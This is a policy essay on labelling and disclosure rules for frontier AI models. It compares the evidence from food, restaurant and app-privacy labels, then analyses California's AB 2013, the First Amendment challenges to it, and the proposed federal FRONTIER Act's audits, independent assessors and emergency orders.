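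A label can become outdated quickly. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 returned from its suspension in July 2026 with a stricter filter. Although Anthropic hadn't changed the model itself, a label from launch day could have been wrong about both safety and usefulness within about three weeks.

Current laws differ on when a developer must update a disclosure. The three states require a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" model, and each large developer explains in its framework how it decides when a model meets that test. AB 2013 is broader because it covers any update that materially changes how a system works or performs, including the results of fine-tuning. It also refers to the system or service, so a new tool or filter could count even if the model stayed the same. Developers must update the European data summary every six months if they keep training on new data, or sooner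 if the change is important.

A label with measured scores could use a tolerance, as the FDA does. The developer would rerun the tests after each change and issue a new label if any score had moved by more than a set amount. It should compare new scores with those on the published label rather than those of the previous version, because otherwise a score could fall ten points, one point at a time, without triggering an update.

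Enforcing a tight tolerance would require large tests. If Alder 2's programming score fell from 65 to 63 percent, a tester using fresh questions each time would need about 9,000 questions before the change and another 9,000 after it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop. Detecting a ten-point drop would take fewer than 400 each time. Regulators might therefore allow small changes in programming skill and save the larger tests for biology and safeguards, where a small change could matter more.

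Old labels should also stay online, with dates. Someone investigating an accident needs to know what the developer was telling customers at the time, and a web page is much easier to replace without notice than printed packaging. The European code has companies keep old versions of the documentation form for ten years after they put the model on the market, though not for the public.

Even an up-to-date label would describe only the model the laboratory tested. A bank that builds a customer service agent on Alder 2 adds its own instructions, data and tools, so the agent may make more or fewer mistakes than the model did. The bank would need to test its own agent, and would use Alder 2's label mainly to decide whether the model was suitable to build on.

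## Whether labels and disclosures change behavior

A label can lead readers to choose a different product, or lead producers to improve their product because they will have to report on it. A bank might reject Alder 2, the invented model with the ten-line label, because 1 percent of attacks get past its safeguards. Or Alder 2's developer might strengthen the safeguards before launch to report a lower number, even if no bank ever read the label.

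A label can change what people choose if they notice it, understand it and have a better option. It can also change what a producer does, which requires only that the producer expects someone important to notice the label. Nobody has yet tested a standard label for frontier models, so the evidence for both effects comes mainly from other products.

### Food labels

*A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors* (Shangguan, Afshin and colleagues, 2018) combined the results of 60 studies of labels on packages and menus. The studies came from 11 countries (Medical Xpress, *Front and center*, 2018) and contained about two million observations, such as reported diets and sales receipts (FoodNavigator-USA, *Study*, 2019). The table gives the average effects.

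| Who changed | What the studies measured | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers | Calories | Down 6.6% |
| Consumers | Total fat | Down 10.6% |
| Consumers | Other unhealthy choices | Down 13.0% |
| Consumers | Vegetables | Up 13.5% |
| Food companies | Sodium in their products | Down 8.9% |
| Food companies | Artificial trans fat in their products | Down 64.3% |

World Obesity's *A Meta Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors* reports that labels did not significantly change how much sodium, saturated fat, fruit or whole grain consumers ate. Labels did lead companies to change how much sodium they put in their products.

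The trans-fat figure is the largest in the table, but it comes from only a handful of studies, and the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 38 to 91 percent. The United States made companies list trans fat from January 1, 2006, and *How Much Can Product Reformulation Improve Diet Quality in Households with Children* describes substantial changes to packaged foods afterwards. Companies could switch to other oils, and listing zero trans fat made a product look better, even if the zero was a result of rounding.

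Food manufacturers faced other pressures besides the trans fat label. Newspapers were covering the link with heart disease, and New York City voted in 2006 to restrict trans fat in restaurants. In 2015 the FDA decided to phase out the main source of artificial trans fat, so labeling had evidently not removed all of it from food.

*Front-of-Package Nutrition Labeling and Its Impact on Food Industry Practices*, a 2023 review of 39 articles, found that companies changed their recipes in response to compulsory labels that shoppers could read at a glance, but not to numbers alone. Under a voluntary scheme, a company can label only its healthier products and leave the rest alone. The review found less trans fat only where companies could earn a positive logo. It covered only front-of-package labels, so it doesn't directly contradict Shangguan and colleagues, but it is a reason not to expect a 64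 percent improvement from every new line on a label.

A label's design also affects what shoppers choose. *Impact of color-coded and warning nutrition labelling schemes* pooled 134 studies and found that traffic-light colors multiplied the odds of choosing a healthier product by 1.5, while warnings such as "high in sugar" multiplied them by 3.61. If half of shoppers would choose the healthier product without a label, those figures imply that 60 percent would with traffic lights and 78 percent would with warnings. It is less clear how long such effects last. *The estimated impact of mandatory front-of-pack nutrition labelling policies*, which projects obesity rates in England, had to assume that the labels' effects stay constant because there was no evidence either way.

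### Restaurant hygiene grades

In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to post letter grades from their health inspections. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) that inspection scores rose, diners began spending more at restaurants with better grades, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20 percent. The grades seemed to change the behavior of both restaurants and diners, and supporters of disclosure cited the study for years.

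*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), by Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader, overturned the health result using more complete hospital data. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state shortly before grading began, so admissions would have fallen anyway as the outbreak ended. They fell just as much in nearby counties that had not changed their grading. Inspection scores did rise, but that could mean cleaner kitchens or more generous inspectors.

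Ho had already found signs of lenient grading elsewhere in *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), which examined more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten places. In San Diego nearly every restaurant got an A, so diners learned almost nothing from the grade. In New York City inspectors were so inconsistent that a restaurant's grade was a poor guide to how clean it would be at the next inspection. Disputes over grades also took up time that inspectors could have spent on more dangerous kitchens.

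A grade or a limit on an AI label would create the same pressure near the boundary. On Alder 2's label, the limit for help with dangerous biology is five percentage points. A developer whose model scored 5.1 would have good reason to ask for a retest, and a laboratory that wanted its business would have a reason to agree. Publishing the measured score along with the grade would at least let readers notice if results clustered just under the limit.

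### App privacy labels

Apple has required privacy labels in its App Store since December 2020. These labels resemble AI disclosures more than food labels do, because they describe software that changes often and developers fill them in without outside testing.

The privacy label is well down an iOS app's page, so a user can download the app without seeing it. Those who read it may not understand it. Shikun Zhang, Yuanyuan Feng and colleagues interviewed 24 iPhone users for *How Usable Are iOS App Privacy Labels?* (2022). The users found the terms unfamiliar and the layout confusing, and had trouble connecting the labels to the settings that control an app's access to data.

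Download figures suggest that some people notice privacy labels. In *The Supply and Demand for Data Privacy* (2021), Bo Bian, Xinchen Ma and Huan Tang compared iPhone apps with their Android versions, which had no such labels at the time. After an app's label appeared, weekly downloads of the iPhone version fell 14 percent relative to the Android version, and the drop was larger for apps that collected more data. Apple was also restricting the tracking that companies use to target advertisements, which may explain part of the drop.

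Many of the labels were wrong. In *Goodbye Tracking?* (2022), Konrad Kollnig, Anastasia Shuba and colleagues found that, among the tested iPhone apps labeled as collecting no data, about 80 percent contained tracking software and more than two-thirds contacted a known tracking company when first opened. A 2023 Mozilla Foundation review compared Google's labels for 40 popular Android apps with the apps' privacy policies and found discrepancies in nearly 80 percent.

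Some of these errors are unintentional, since app makers often use code from other companies without knowing everything it collects. But if an accurate label reduces an app's downloads by 14 percent and nobody checks labels, careful developers lose customers to careless ones. An AI label that developers filled in themselves would have the same problem, which would get worse as more customers relied on the label.

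### What AI developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project led by Stanford researchers, scores developers out of 100 on how much they make public. It awards points for disclosing facts about a model, its data and its use, whether or not the facts are reassuring.

| Edition | Average score |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | 37 |
| May 2024 | 58 |
| December 2025 | 41 |

In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), ten developers were most open about the facts that help sell a model. They earned 62 percent of the available points for describing what their models could do, but 24 percent for risks, 20 percent for training data and 17 percent for computation.

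*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reported better scores in every area. The researchers had asked developers to submit reports, and much of the gain came from information the companies published for the first time in response. An outside scorecard can therefore get companies to disclose more, which is a small example of a label changing producers' behavior.

The later drop from 58 to 41 is harder to interpret because *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) used new indicators and scored a different group of companies. The team invited 23 companies to take part. Seven prepared reports, and the team wrote another six itself. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, which shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business. But IBM sells mainly to businesses and does not compete for the most capable model, so it has fewer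 secrets to protect than OpenAI or Google.

The first responses to California's training-data law, AB 2013, were also uneven. Shen and colleagues reviewed three of them soon after the January 2026 deadline. Google's was about as general as OpenAI's, with one brief statement covering services from advertising to YouTube and Gemini. Google disclosed that its data may include copyrighted and personal material. Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to address every item in the law. Shen and colleagues judged none of the three specific enough to protect copyright or personal data, or to lead to better training practices. Three companies are too few to measure compliance across the industry, and it was too early to expect the law to have changed training practices.

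### Three gaps between a rule and its purpose

Shen and colleagues argue that laws on training data rest on three fallacies, each an assumption that one step in a disclosure scheme will happen on its own. They cite the food label as a warning, but some of their criticisms fit it better than others.

The specification gap is the difference between what a law is meant to achieve and the facts it requires developers to disclose. AB 2013's supporters hoped it would protect privacy and copyright and reduce bias. The summaries it requires are too general to show whose work or personal details a company used, and an auditor would need a large random sample of the data to check whether they represent the public. Even representative data would not guarantee a fair model, because developers can give some examples more weight than others during training. After industry groups objected, lawmakers also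 made the bill vaguer by changing "a description" of the data to "a high-level summary" and letting developers give the amount as a range.

Food labels mostly report what the reader needs to know. Someone limiting salt needs to know how much sodium is in the soup, and the label gives that number. The trans-fat line likewise listed the amount of the harmful ingredient itself. The parts of an AI label that reported how a model behaves in a test would have the same advantage, but parts that described the training data would have much less of it, because readers would have to guess the data's effects.

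The enforcement gap, the difference between what a rule requires and what companies do, is wide for food labels. Between 1998 and 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions for misleading labels, and federal law gives shoppers no right to sue over them. Competitors can sue, and in 2014 the Supreme Court let the juice company POM Wonderful proceed against Coca-Cola over a "pomegranate blueberry" drink that contained 0.3 percent pomegranate juice, though a jury later sided with Coca-Cola.

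AB 2013 doesn't name an agency to enforce it. California would probably use its Unfair Competition Law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, while the EU can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. Popular AI reports that the state's Justice Department has asked for money to monitor and enforce AB 2013, so this gap in enforcement may narrow. Private plaintiffs would have to show that the missing disclosure itself cost them money.

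A frank summary could also cost a developer far more than a vague one, because copyright owners could use it as evidence in a lawsuit. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to settle claims that it had downloaded pirated copies.

Trans fat fell even though food labels were weakly enforced, which suggests that a label can work without many prosecutions. But any laboratory can measure the fat in a cookie, so a company that lied would risk exposure by a rival or a newspaper. Outsiders can't reliably work out what data went into a finished model. They can learn more when a court orders a company to produce records, but someone reading a summary on a website can't compel that. In a copyright case in September 2026, Meta had identified only nine magazine issues over 17 years as training material, and Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*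 reports that the judge found that number hard to believe.

Shen and colleagues' last fallacy, the impact gap, arises when companies disclose accurate information and nothing improves. Readers may not understand the information, they may have no better product to switch to, or companies may respond in a way nobody wanted. Trans fat labeling avoided all three problems, since one number was easy to compare and other oils were available. Sesame labeling ran into the third. When the United States made sesame a labeled allergen in 2023, some bakeries began adding it to their bread and listing it, because that was easier than keeping every trace out. This left people with the allergy with less to eat, even though the labels were accurate.

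Google's statement that its data may include copyrighted and personal material resembles the bakers' solution. It protects the company from the charge that it left something out, but it doesn't help anyone choose a model. Switching is also difficult if every leading model was trained on most of the public web. Developers do differ in how well their safeguards work, so a label reporting this would give readers more of a choice than one about data.

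### The case against mandated disclosure

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider criticize disclosure rules more broadly. A disclosure rule works only if lawmakers ask for the right facts, companies present them properly, and people read, understand and use them. Ben-Shahar and Schneider think the last step nearly always fails. Most people dislike studying complicated choices and want advice, not data. Even if each form were short, people would meet too many in a year to read them all. A one-page AI label could solve the problem of length, but it would add to the number of forms.

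They also have a political explanation for why such rules keep spreading. Disclosure costs the government little, and companies usually prefer it to limits on what they can sell. Legislators can therefore say they have acted, and may never consider a stronger rule.

There is good evidence that few people read disclosures. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked 48,154 visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the license agreement, and most of those left too quickly to have read much of it.

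The usual reply is that a few expert readers can act for everyone else. Shen and colleagues want disclosure laws to serve journalists, academics and nonprofits, who can turn complicated documents into advice. It is enough for one person in a thousand to read a disclosure if that person buys software for a bank or writes for a newspaper, though not if they are an ordinary shopper. Greenhouse gas reports offer some support for this view. Hardly any consumers read them, but according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), a federal appeals court recently credited studies in which mandatory reporting cut companies' emissions by about 7 to 8 percent.

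Customers have less reason to act on a safety label for frontier AI than on a food label. A shopper who avoids trans fat protects her own heart, but a customer who picks the model least likely to help a terrorist gets almost none of the benefit and may put up with more refusals of harmless requests. Even a customer who understood the label perfectly might reasonably ignore its most important line. Pressure on catastrophic risk would therefore have to come from insurers, investors, reporters and officials, who need results they can compare and check. The transparency reports that state laws now require seldom provide such results, because each developer chooses its own tests.

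### Compelled speech

A government that orders a company to publish something is regulating its speech, so a US developer can challenge a compulsory label under the First Amendment. The outcome depends heavily on which test the court applies. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three:

- Strict scrutiny, which few laws survive, is the default when a law dictates what someone must say.
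- The *Central Hudson* test covers commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and demand no more than necessary.
- The *Zauderer* test covers commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial". They need only be reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome, and most survive.

Courts used to apply the lenient third test to most factual disclosures. In 2018 the Supreme Court refused to apply it to notices that California required in crisis pregnancy centers, because abortion is controversial. Companies have since argued that many other subjects are controversial. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, applied strict scrutiny and blocked a state law that made social media companies report how they handled hate speech and misinformation.

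The same court's ruling of November 9, 2026 on California's climate disclosure laws is the best recent guide to what an AI label could include. By a divided vote, the judges let the state require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. They blocked requirements to report indirect emissions, which come from other businesses such as suppliers, and the financial risks of climate change (Stempel, *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the risk reports would have made companies predict future laws and lawsuits and give value-laden opinions on a contested subject.

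By that reasoning, a measured score for a developer's own model looks fairly safe from challenge because it is a fact about the product. A summary of catastrophic risk, which all three state frontier laws require from large developers, is more open to challenge because it contains predictions. States could answer that the summary describes tests the company has already run under its own safety framework, and that customers need it to judge what they are buying. No court has decided this yet.

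The ruling also leaves label designers with a difficult choice between warnings and bare scores. Food warnings change shoppers' choices more than traffic-light colors do, but a warning expresses a judgment, and Sokhansanj and Arnold note that courts have struck down cancer warnings where scientists disagreed about the danger. A bare score is easier to defend in court, but customers are more likely to overlook it.

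xAI's challenge to AB 2013 will test how far this protection for factual disclosure extends. Besides its speech claim, the company argues that the law is too vague and takes its trade secrets. Judge Jesus Bernal refused in March to suspend it, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of his reasoning. He treated the summaries as commercial speech but applied *Central Hudson* rather than the easier *Zauderer* test. He was unimpressed by the complaint that "dataset" is vague, since xAI had used the word with ease throughout its own complaint. Still, he saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, because evidence might show that high-level summaries are of little use to consumers.

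Whether disclosure changes behavior is therefore a legal question as well as a practical one. In the climate case, California could point to studies of falling emissions. xAI told the appeals court that the only interest the state had offered for AB 2013 was "consumer curiosity", which the lower court itself considered insufficient (MLex, *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court*, 2026). California replies that the summaries help people compare models and see where the models' biases or limits might come from.

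Outside groups have backed the state. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues for a relaxed test whenever a law gives the public accurate facts about a product. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026) describes another brief, supported by 28 scholars and civil society groups, which argues that xAI has already published its summary without apparent harm.

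The appeal was still undecided in late November. The judges would normally have to follow the climate decision unless a larger panel or the Supreme Court overturned it. Much of what AB 2013 requires is factual and concerns the developer's own work, which should help California. The requirement to disclose whether the data include copyrighted material may be harder to defend, since it concerns other people's property. The appeal decides only whether xAI gets temporary relief. Bernal has paused the rest of the case until the appeal is decided, so even a quick ruling would leave the constitutional question open.

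## How the FRONTIER Act would combine disclosure, audits and emergency powers

Disclosure does little if nobody checks it, and an auditor who finds a serious danger needs someone with the power to act. The FRONTIER Act, which two House members introduced in July 2026, would combine disclosure, audits and emergency powers in one federal law. Developers would publish safety frameworks, auditors would check that the companies followed them, and licensed assessors would judge whether the biggest companies' frameworks were good enough. An assessor that found an imminent danger would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce, who could order the company to stop training, selling or using the model.

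### From discussion draft to bill

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a much longer draft in early June, the Great American AI Act. Its topics ranged from workforce development to international standards, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the draft would have required large developers to hire independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that judge whether a developer's risk controls are adequate. The director of CAISI, the federal testing office, would have licensed the IVOs.

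Much of the opposition concerned preemption, the power of a federal law to override state laws. The draft would have overridden some state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). King recounts in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* that more than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against this. King supports the bill and works at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank.

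The sponsors spent seven weeks reworking the draft and introduced H.R. 9925 on July 23. They kept the parts about frontier developers, narrowed the preemption and added the emergency power. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* still showed the bill pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that no AI bill had reached the House floor. Senate talks had also stalled, and Ted Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The FRONTIER Act will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress enacts it first.

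### Three tiers of developer

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is a bill that sorts companies by computation, revenue and spending on AI development. It counts revenue and spending over the previous 36 months, including those of affiliated companies.

| Tier | Who qualifies | What the tier adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency reports for new models; incident reports within 72 hours |
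| Large | Also has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | A published safety framework, a yearly compliance audit, registration, and regular reports on risks from internal use |
| Very large | Also has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Ongoing assessment by an IVO |

Probably about five companies would count as very large today.

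The compliance audit closely follows the one in Illinois, except that the auditor could also demand access to staff and systems. An IVO, not the auditor, would judge whether the framework is strict enough, and only for very large developers.

Illinois instead classifies a developer as large if it had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The firms below are invented, and each has trained a model above the compute threshold.

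| Firm | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | FRONTIER Act | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birch | $300 million | $4 billion | Large | Not large |
| Cedar | $1.8 billion, with $700 million in the last year | $800 million | Lowest tier | Large |
| Dogwood | None | $12 billion | Lowest tier | Not large |
| Elm | $40 billion | $60 billion | Very large | Large |

Birch earned less in three years than the annual revenue at which Illinois requires an audit, so it would need a federal audit but not a state one. The federal result seems better, because a well-funded startup can train a dangerous model long before it has much to sell. Cedar earns substantial revenue but spends little on training its models, so it would need only the state audit.

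King wants Congress to close a gap in the tiers. A company must pass both the revenue test and the spending test to move up a tier, so a research company with no revenue stays in the lowest tier however much it spends. Dogwood, for example, could spend $12 billion on unreleased models and have to give the government only incident reports. King would classify a company as very large if it passed either test.

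The bill also lets the Commerce Department raise the compute threshold but not lower it, which could leave out dangerous models as training gets more efficient. King would let officials move the threshold in either direction and would also cover models that score high enough on tests for dangerous abilities.

### Licensing the assessors instead of the models

The bill does not require a developer to get approval before it trains or releases a model. Large developers must register, which only involves paying a fee and filing a disclosure statement with facts about their offices, owners and contacts. This requirement resembles a license because a large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current statement.

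The license requirement would apply to the IVOs. An applicant would send a plan to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The plan would describe the applicant's tests and measures, its staff's qualifications and how it would keep its methods up to date. Before granting a license, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate.

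An IVO would lose its license if it strayed seriously from its plan, lost its independence or relied on obsolete methods. It would also lose its license if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate protections, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. *Certified Safe* would make developers prove that their models are safe, but this bill would instead require assessors to prove that their methods work. Reviewing a handful of assessors' plans would take far fewer staff than reviewing every model, but officials would then rely on the assessors' judgment about the models.

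Each very large developer would choose its own IVO and give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems. At least every six months, the IVO would send a report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, making it harder for the developer to get the findings softened before the Under Secretary sees them. The developer would have 14 days to describe what it will fix, and the IVO would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether those fixes are enough. The public would get a summary and a redacted copy. Federal officials could ask for the full report, but Illinois officials have no clear right to see it.

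The IVO's advice would not bind the developer by itself. The bill sets penalties for refusing access or failing to respond to a report, but none for failing an assessment or rejecting a recommended fix. The Under Secretary's regulations could make some fixes compulsory, because the bill requires them to cover "circumstances mandating corrective action". Without such a rule, a developer could keep selling a model with protections its IVO considers inadequate, and the government could use its emergency power only once the danger was imminent.

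### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

An IVO would judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as protections good enough that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each. This amounts to comparing two expected values:

B > p × L

Here B is the model's expected benefit in a year, p is the chance that it contributes to a catastrophe that year, and L is the loss if it does.

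Suppose a model brings benefits worth $2 billion a year, and the worst plausible disaster would kill 100,000 people. At $13 million a life, roughly the figure the US Department of Transportation uses to weigh safety rules, the loss would be $1.3 trillion. The model passes if the yearly chance of disaster is below about 0.15 percent, or 1 in 650. An assessor who puts the chance at 1 in 10,000 would calculate an expected loss of $130 million and pass the model easily, while another who puts it at 1 in 100 would get $13 billion and fail it, and nobody has the data to show which estimate is right.

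The test also allows more danger from a more useful product. If the same model brought $50 billion a year in benefits, it would pass with a 1 in 27 chance of killing 100,000 people. Once a model passed, the test wouldn't require its developer to add a cheap safeguard that halved the remaining risk. The bill doesn't specify whose benefits count, over what period, or whether to subtract the benefits customers could get from a safer rival.

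Including benefits does let an assessor approve a useful model that carries some risk, as the FDA does with drugs. The assessor also wouldn't need to know the exact odds, because it could calculate the break-even chance, as above, and then judge whether the tests and safeguards give good grounds for believing that the real chance is well below it. If the evidence were too weak to tell, the IVO could report that, because the bill requires it to describe the limits of its assessment. But the bill doesn't specify whether a developer passes or fails in that case. In practice, the Under Secretary would settle much of this by deciding which assessors' plans to approve.

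### From a referral to a shutdown

If an IVO determines that a model's weak protections pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. Only very large developers must have IVOs, so Birch and Dogwood would have no outside assessor with this duty. Their incident reports would go to the Under Secretary, who must review them but doesn't have to pass them on. The Secretary doesn't have to act on a referral either.

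The bill defines a catastrophic risk as any foreseeable and material risk of certain disasters, and an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". A "present" risk could mean one that exists today. On that reading, the Secretary could restrict a model with dangerous abilities even if nobody was about to misuse it. A court might instead apply the ordinary meaning of "imminent".

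The Secretary could start with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination. Before that, the developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. The table shows the longest timetable the bill allows for one provisional order and one final order.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer receives the provisional order, which takes effect at once |
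| 10 | Last day for the developer to ask for a hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the Secretary to decide, if the developer asked on day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order ends unless the Secretary has issued a final order |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 ends unless the Secretary renews it |

A developer could shorten the provisional order by asking for a hearing immediately, because the order would end seven days after the Secretary's decision. If the developer asked on day 1, the order would end by day 38 unless a final order replaced it. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The government would therefore bear the burden of proof, unlike under approval regulation, but the Secretary or an officer the Secretary chooses would decide whether the government had met it.

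A final order requires a written finding with facts and reasons. The Secretary could renew the order every 90 days indefinitely, with a new finding each time. If the Secretary has published methods for assessing such risks, the department must apply them before making a finding, but the Secretary could avoid this requirement by not publishing any.

A developer could not ask a judge to overturn a provisional order until a final order followed, unless it claimed the law itself was unconstitutional. It could then sue in the federal district court in Washington, which would have to set a schedule within 10 days. The judge could overturn a final order that was arbitrary or unlawful, but the restrictions would normally stay in force during the case. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was off the market for less than three weeks in June 2026, so a similar episode under this bill could easily end before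 any judge reviewed it. The delay in court review would also be a weakness if courts treated an order as a prior restraint on speech.

The bill would still improve on the June process. Each order would have to describe the danger and state the conditions for lifting the restrictions, and Congress would get a copy within three days. These orders would also become the only way for federal officials, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials who gave a different reason, such as ordinary export policy, might avoid that limit.

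An order would cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its answers. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly work with them. Someone who had independently downloaded the weights could keep using them.

### Penalties for a 30-day violation

For most of the bill's penalties, each day counts as a separate violation, so a month without an audit could cost a developer much more than it would in Illinois.

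| Violation lasting 30 days | Maximum civil penalty |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act: no current registration | $300,000 |
| FRONTIER Act: no framework or compliance audit | $30 million |
| FRONTIER Act: refusing an IVO access | $30 million |
| FRONTIER Act: disobeying an emergency order | $300 million |
| Illinois: no audit, treated as one first violation | $1 million |

A company just above the revenue threshold for a very large developer takes in an average of about $4.6 million a day. The penalty for disobeying an emergency order would be $10 million a day, more than twice that, so continuing to sell the model would make no financial sense. Elm, which takes in about $37 million a day, might be able to afford the fine. Its executives would still have a strong reason to obey, because anyone who deliberately broke an emergency order could also go to prison for up to 10 years.

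### Overriding state laws

The FRONTIER Act would prevent states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage that risk, or incident reporting. States could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI and enforce general laws. California's AB 2013 would probably survive, because the training-data summaries it requires mainly concern matters such as copyright and privacy.

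In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, cosponsor Scott Peters argues for uniform standards instead of separate rules in fifty states. King adds that state rules could duplicate or conflict with one another. This is mostly a concern about the future, since the three current state frontier laws differ little apart from the Illinois audit. The narrower clause won over some opponents. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, opposed the June draft but endorsed the bill, according to Capitol Releases.

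Other supporters still object to the timing. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which promotes audits of frontier developers, wants state laws to stay in force until the federal replacements are ready. Its comments appear in *What They're Saying*, a collection of mostly favorable reactions published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The preemption clause has no delayed start, but frameworks and compliance audits would not be due for a year. If the clause overrides California's law, a company could take down the framework it must now publish there and not post another until the federal deadline. The duty to hire an IVO would start a year after Commerce licensed the first one able to take a client, so companies might not have to hire one for two years or more.

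It isn't entirely clear that the clause covers existing laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as the clause's targets, and the bill would stop states from enforcing laws as well as adopting them. But a state could argue that a duty it created in 2025 is not "new". The sponsors could settle this by naming the three laws in the bill.

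The preemption also has no end date, while the June draft's would have lasted three years. Nothing in the bill would restore the state laws if a court struck down the federal disclosure rules as compelled speech. Cedar would lose its Illinois audit without getting a federal one in its place.

### Private assessors and public standards

King's main argument for the bill is that it doesn't write today's technical standards into law, where they would soon be out of date. Competing IVOs could improve their methods as the science advances. Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent verification, makes the same case and stresses that the government could revoke the license of an IVO whose work proved unreliable.

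Competition might not reward the most careful assessors, though. King expects developers to avoid IVOs that are slow, incompetent or expensive, but a thorough assessment may be slower and cost more. The bill requires IVOs to disclose their funding and asks the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, to report each year on their independence. But developers could still choose and pay their assessors, the arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat. The Under Secretary could order another assessment to check the first one's findings, much like Gujarat's repeat readings.

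The bill would also protect IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed. Victims could sue only over deaths or serious injuries, and would need clear and convincing evidence of willful misconduct. This should persuade more firms to become assessors, but it leaves the threat of losing a license as the main check on careless ones, and that threat depends on officials who can recognize bad work.

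*The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* predicts that the Under Secretary's office would be unprepared and too weak. King reports that the June draft would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, while the FRONTIER Act authorizes no money for the new office, and its fees on developers would cover only the cost of registration. The office would have 180 days to write three sets of rules, but one major federal rule usually takes longer.

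Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants the government to set the standards and do the first assessments itself, because there is no private market for assessments yet. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* lists six minimum conditions for a federal law, some of which the FRONTIER Act would only partly meet.

| ARI's condition | What the FRONTIER Act would do |
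|---|---|
| Developers don't set the standards alone | Commerce sets minimum requirements, but developers write their own risk thresholds |
| Government sets and enforces mandatory standards | Frameworks and audits are mandatory, but the bill sets no penalty for failing an IVO's assessment |
| Models pass an evaluation before release | Developers report their risk assessments, but models don't have to pass |
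| Clear rules for restricting dangerous models | Emergency orders, limited to imminent catastrophic risk |
| Independent checks, done first by government | Private auditors and IVOs from the start |
| Narrow preemption, only alongside a strong federal law | Narrow in subject, but it starts before most federal duties |

In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI considers the bill an improvement on the June draft but objects that it gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. The bill does let any member of the public, presumably including employees, confidentially report a serious safety incident, but it would not protect employees from being fired for doing so.

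OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a blueprint for federal legislation. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's came out on June 2, the same week that the House draft appeared and Altman met congressional leaders. The two lower tiers of the FRONTIER Act largely follow the state frontier laws that OpenAI has endorsed. The emergency power would give officials some of the legal power Anthropic wants them to have to block unsafe releases, but it would not let them hold back a model merely because its developer had failed an assessment.

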